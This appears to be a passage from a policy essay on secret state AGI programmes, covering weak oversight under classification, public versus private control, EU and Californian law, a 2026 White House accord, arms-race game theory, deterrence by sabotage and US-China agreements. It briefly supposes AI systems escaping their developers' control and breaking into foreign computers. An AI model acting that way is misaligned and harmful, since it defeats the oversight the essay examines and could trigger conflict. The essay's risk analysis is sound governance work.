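Classification restricts information to people with security clearance and a need to know it. For the most sensitive American defence programmes, the law allows the Pentagon to brief only a few senior members of Congress, who cannot take what they hear to an independent expert. Courts can act only if somebody brings a case, and someone harmed by a secret system might not know it existed. If a case did begin, the government could ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which can end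 the case. Outside researchers could not test the system.

Inspectors general, who investigate American government departments from within, would still provide some check, since they can demand documents and hear complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets the report within 60 days, minus any parts that would endanger national security. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that such offices have the expertise to judge an AGI project, and suggests a special inspector general like the one who monitored the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

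Whistleblowers would have weaker protection than they might expect. American law protects a contractor's employee who reports "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree on whether an AI system poses one. It is also unclear whether the law protects staff who use an agency's official channel for dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. In a classified programme, even a protected employee could report only to people with clearance, and telling a newspaper could be a crime.

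The number of people who know about a system affects safety as well as secrecy. Suppose each person who examines it has a 1% chance of noticing a certain flaw. Twenty people would have an 18% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99^20), and 300 would have a 95% chance. An insider with full access would be more likely to notice the flaw than an outsider using a public website. But people who work together tend to share assumptions, so twenty colleagues would be less likely to find it than twenty independent reviewers with the same access.

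A small circle would also have a great deal of power. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a system capable of defeating foreign armies would give whoever controlled it a similar advantage over everyone else in their own country. A coup would become much easier. Countries rely partly on soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and an AI that did soldiers' work would need to put the constitution above its operators' instructions. In a secret project, the operators might be the only people able to check whether it did.

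### Public or private control

One argument for state ownership is that a few companies already hold this power, and voters cannot remove their directors. Competition also weakens the companies' promises. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single national project could set a limit and keep to it without worrying about domestic competitors. It could also protect its models better. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found that a company may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model.

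The argument against state ownership is that it would give the government direct control of a powerful new technology on top of the army and the police. It would also remove a check that has recently worked. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms and win a ruling against the government in court, whereas the head of a government laboratory with the same objections could only resign or complain internally. Nationalisation would not end the pressure to cut corners either, because competition with other states would replace competition between companies. Katzke and Futerman add that concentrating the work for security would make it easier for an enemy to destroy in one attack.

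The strongest argument for public ownership depends on the public knowing about the project. An acknowledged programme with a strong board might be more accountable than several private laboratories. A secret one would have the disadvantages of state power without its main advantage, accountability to voters, because they can't judge a programme they have never heard of.

### What current law requires

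Most AI regulation takes effect when a developer offers a product to others, which leaves gaps for models used only internally. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to its preamble, a model that a company uses purely for its own internal work generally doesn't count as being on the market, provided the work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A European defence ministry could therefore train and use a secret model almost entirely outside the Act.

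California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally escapes their control. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of internal use, which the office need not publish. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. However, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a Californian law could not regulate a federal military programme in any case.

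The main commitment at federal level is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an external auditor should also assess it, and an independent board committee should receive the results. Because the accord covers training, it applies to models the public has never seen.

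The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he also promised, on the day he signed it, never to stifle the technology's growth. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to have its board committee review compliance by then.

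These are useful steps for the companies that signed, but the accord does not require them to tell the public or Congress what the auditors find. It also doesn't apply to models the government trains for itself. Even the government's approach to regulation has been partly secret, and Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it.

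### The Manhattan Trap

Secrecy may also lead other states to make dangerous decisions. Katzke and Futerman examine the case for an American race to superintelligence, which they define as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. They accept the case's assumptions and ask what else follows from them.

The case for racing has two premises:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over all others.
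2. States understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

The first premise holds only if the new system improves military power very suddenly, because other states could keep up with gradual progress or interfere before it was complete. The system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by preventing an enemy from retaliating. AGI as defined at the beginning might do neither. Katzke and Futerman think a state could benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case developing it first would matter much less.

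If both premises are true, however, America's rivals must also see its project as a threat to their survival. They would have good reason to steal the technology or destroy the data centres before the work was finished. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Good security would not remove the danger, because a rival whose spies cannot get in has more reason to attack. If its spies do get in, the rival keeps up and the race achieves little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

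Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have realised how important superintelligence is, but then there would be nobody to race against. They might believe they could still win, but the race would then have to be close, leaving no time for safety. Or the state might hide its progress, which is the fourth premise of the argument for a secret brute-force programme. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work at the scale required. The evidence on power, chips and staff supports this view for anything like the crash programme. The support is less clear for a site with 100,000 chips, which a state might put inside a steelworks that already used a lot of electricity.

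A state that avoided war could still lose control of what it had built. The premises also make this more dangerous, because a system strong enough to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in ability that the first premise requires would leave engineers hardly any time to adapt their methods. Even if the state kept control, the concentration of power described above might destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

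Someone who accepts all this might still think a race inevitable. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. But the example leaves out the other dangers. If building also brought an independent 15% chance of war, the total risk would be 23.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and holding back would be safer. Even with no risk of war, holding back would be safer if a reliable agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese system from 20% to 5%.

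For this reason Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. The table uses the numbers from their example. The American result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

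Katzke and Futerman print the two unequal results the other way round. By the usual convention, that order would make holding back the best choice whatever the other side did. This contradicts their description, so it is probably a slip.

If p is the probability that China holds back, the United States can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the United States would have to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back. If it were above 10, racing would be better no matter what China did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would then need to punish cheating as well as detect it.

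The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a hidden programme could do harm before it produced anything. If each government thinks the other might have one, p falls on both sides, and two states that would rather hold back may end up racing. Verification methods would raise p. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

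History gives some reason to doubt the prediction of war. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union was working on one, yet neither country attacked the other's programme. Governments may be more cautious, or less certain about new weapons, than the second premise implies. But a state that doubts the decisive advantage also has less reason to race. Some leaders do seem to believe in that advantage. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's name for AI, "super intelligence".

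### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could prevent a race instead of starting a war. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each major power knows that rivals will disable any project that threatens to give it dominance, so none of them attempts one. Rivals could use covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, the bombing of a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a situation that may soon exist, and say they are not recommending attacks.

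*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three precedents for the idea: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They show that states are willing to sabotage a dangerous project, but they are weaker evidence for deterrence. None of these countries had given up its programme out of fear of sabotage, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. The targets were also either already at war with the saboteurs or much weaker than the United States, so the saboteurs had less reason to fear retaliation than if they had targeted another great power in peacetime.

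*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that stable deterrence requires each side to see enough of the other's work. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a secret programme would bring a state a gain of G if it succeeded and a loss of L if a rival found and sabotaged it, and let q be the chance of that. The gamble is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × G > q × L

and deterrence therefore works only if q is greater than G ÷ (G + L). When the gain and the loss are equal, the rival must have more than a 50% chance of stopping the programme. If sabotage would merely cost the state some computers and a year's delay, while success would bring dominance worth nine times as much, the chance must exceed 90%. But if discovery could lead to a war nine times as bad as success would be good, a 10% chance is enough.

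Deterrence against a hidden programme is therefore either unreliable or very dangerous. The threat of mild sabotage deters only a state that is almost sure its rivals will find the programme, so deterring a state that expects to stay hidden will require a much worse threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that if projects had defences that could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. A secret military programme would probably have such defences, since its computers would have no connection to the internet and might be underground. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would also disconnect the main data centres from outside networks.

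A brute-force programme on the crash programme's scale would be the easiest kind to deter, because a rival's intelligence service would almost certainly find it, and its power supply alone would offer many targets. A smaller programme with better ideas would be harder to find and might also be more likely to succeed.

Analysts could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret AGI project. Suppose one large data centre in 500 belongs to such a project, and analysts correctly identify 90% of the secret ones but wrongly suspect 1% of the rest. For every 500 data centres, they would flag roughly six, and only about 15% of their suspicions would be right. A government that attacked on this evidence would usually hit an ordinary data centre. Uncertainty about a project's capability makes the decision harder. A state that acts early may attack a harmless project, but if it waits for proof,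 it may find that the system already exists, much as the Soviet bomb arrived years before the CIA expected it.

The most promising feature of MAIM may be that it gives states a reason to be open. A government whose ordinary data centres could become targets would benefit from letting rivals confirm that they are ordinary. Governments would need to talk to each other to arrange a way of doing this before a crisis.

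### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House statement and the official Chinese summary both included the point.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, both sides again published matching texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November according to the American text, and in November according to the Chinese one. Neither quoted passage commits either country to limit or disclose any AI project.

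Officials described the dialogue more ambitiously. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, raised the possibility of discussing AI agents that nobody could control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump was less encouraging, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to others, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

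Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and later of moderate safety regulations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

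| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Topics such as uncontrollable agents and weapons |
| November 2026 | Nothing on military decisions | People involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" |

The November understanding goes beyond nuclear weapons and could still be worth something if both leaders meant it. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have yet to settle which actions count as major, or how much a person must do to count as involved. The understanding concerns the use of AI in military operations, so a state could fully comply while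 secretly training the most powerful system in the world.

The incident channel might be more useful against the dangers of secrecy. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American computers, a quick call could stop the US government from mistaking the accident for an attack. But the Chinese government would first have to admit that the system existed, and if it came from a secret military programme, officials might wait until they were sure the Americans had already traced it.
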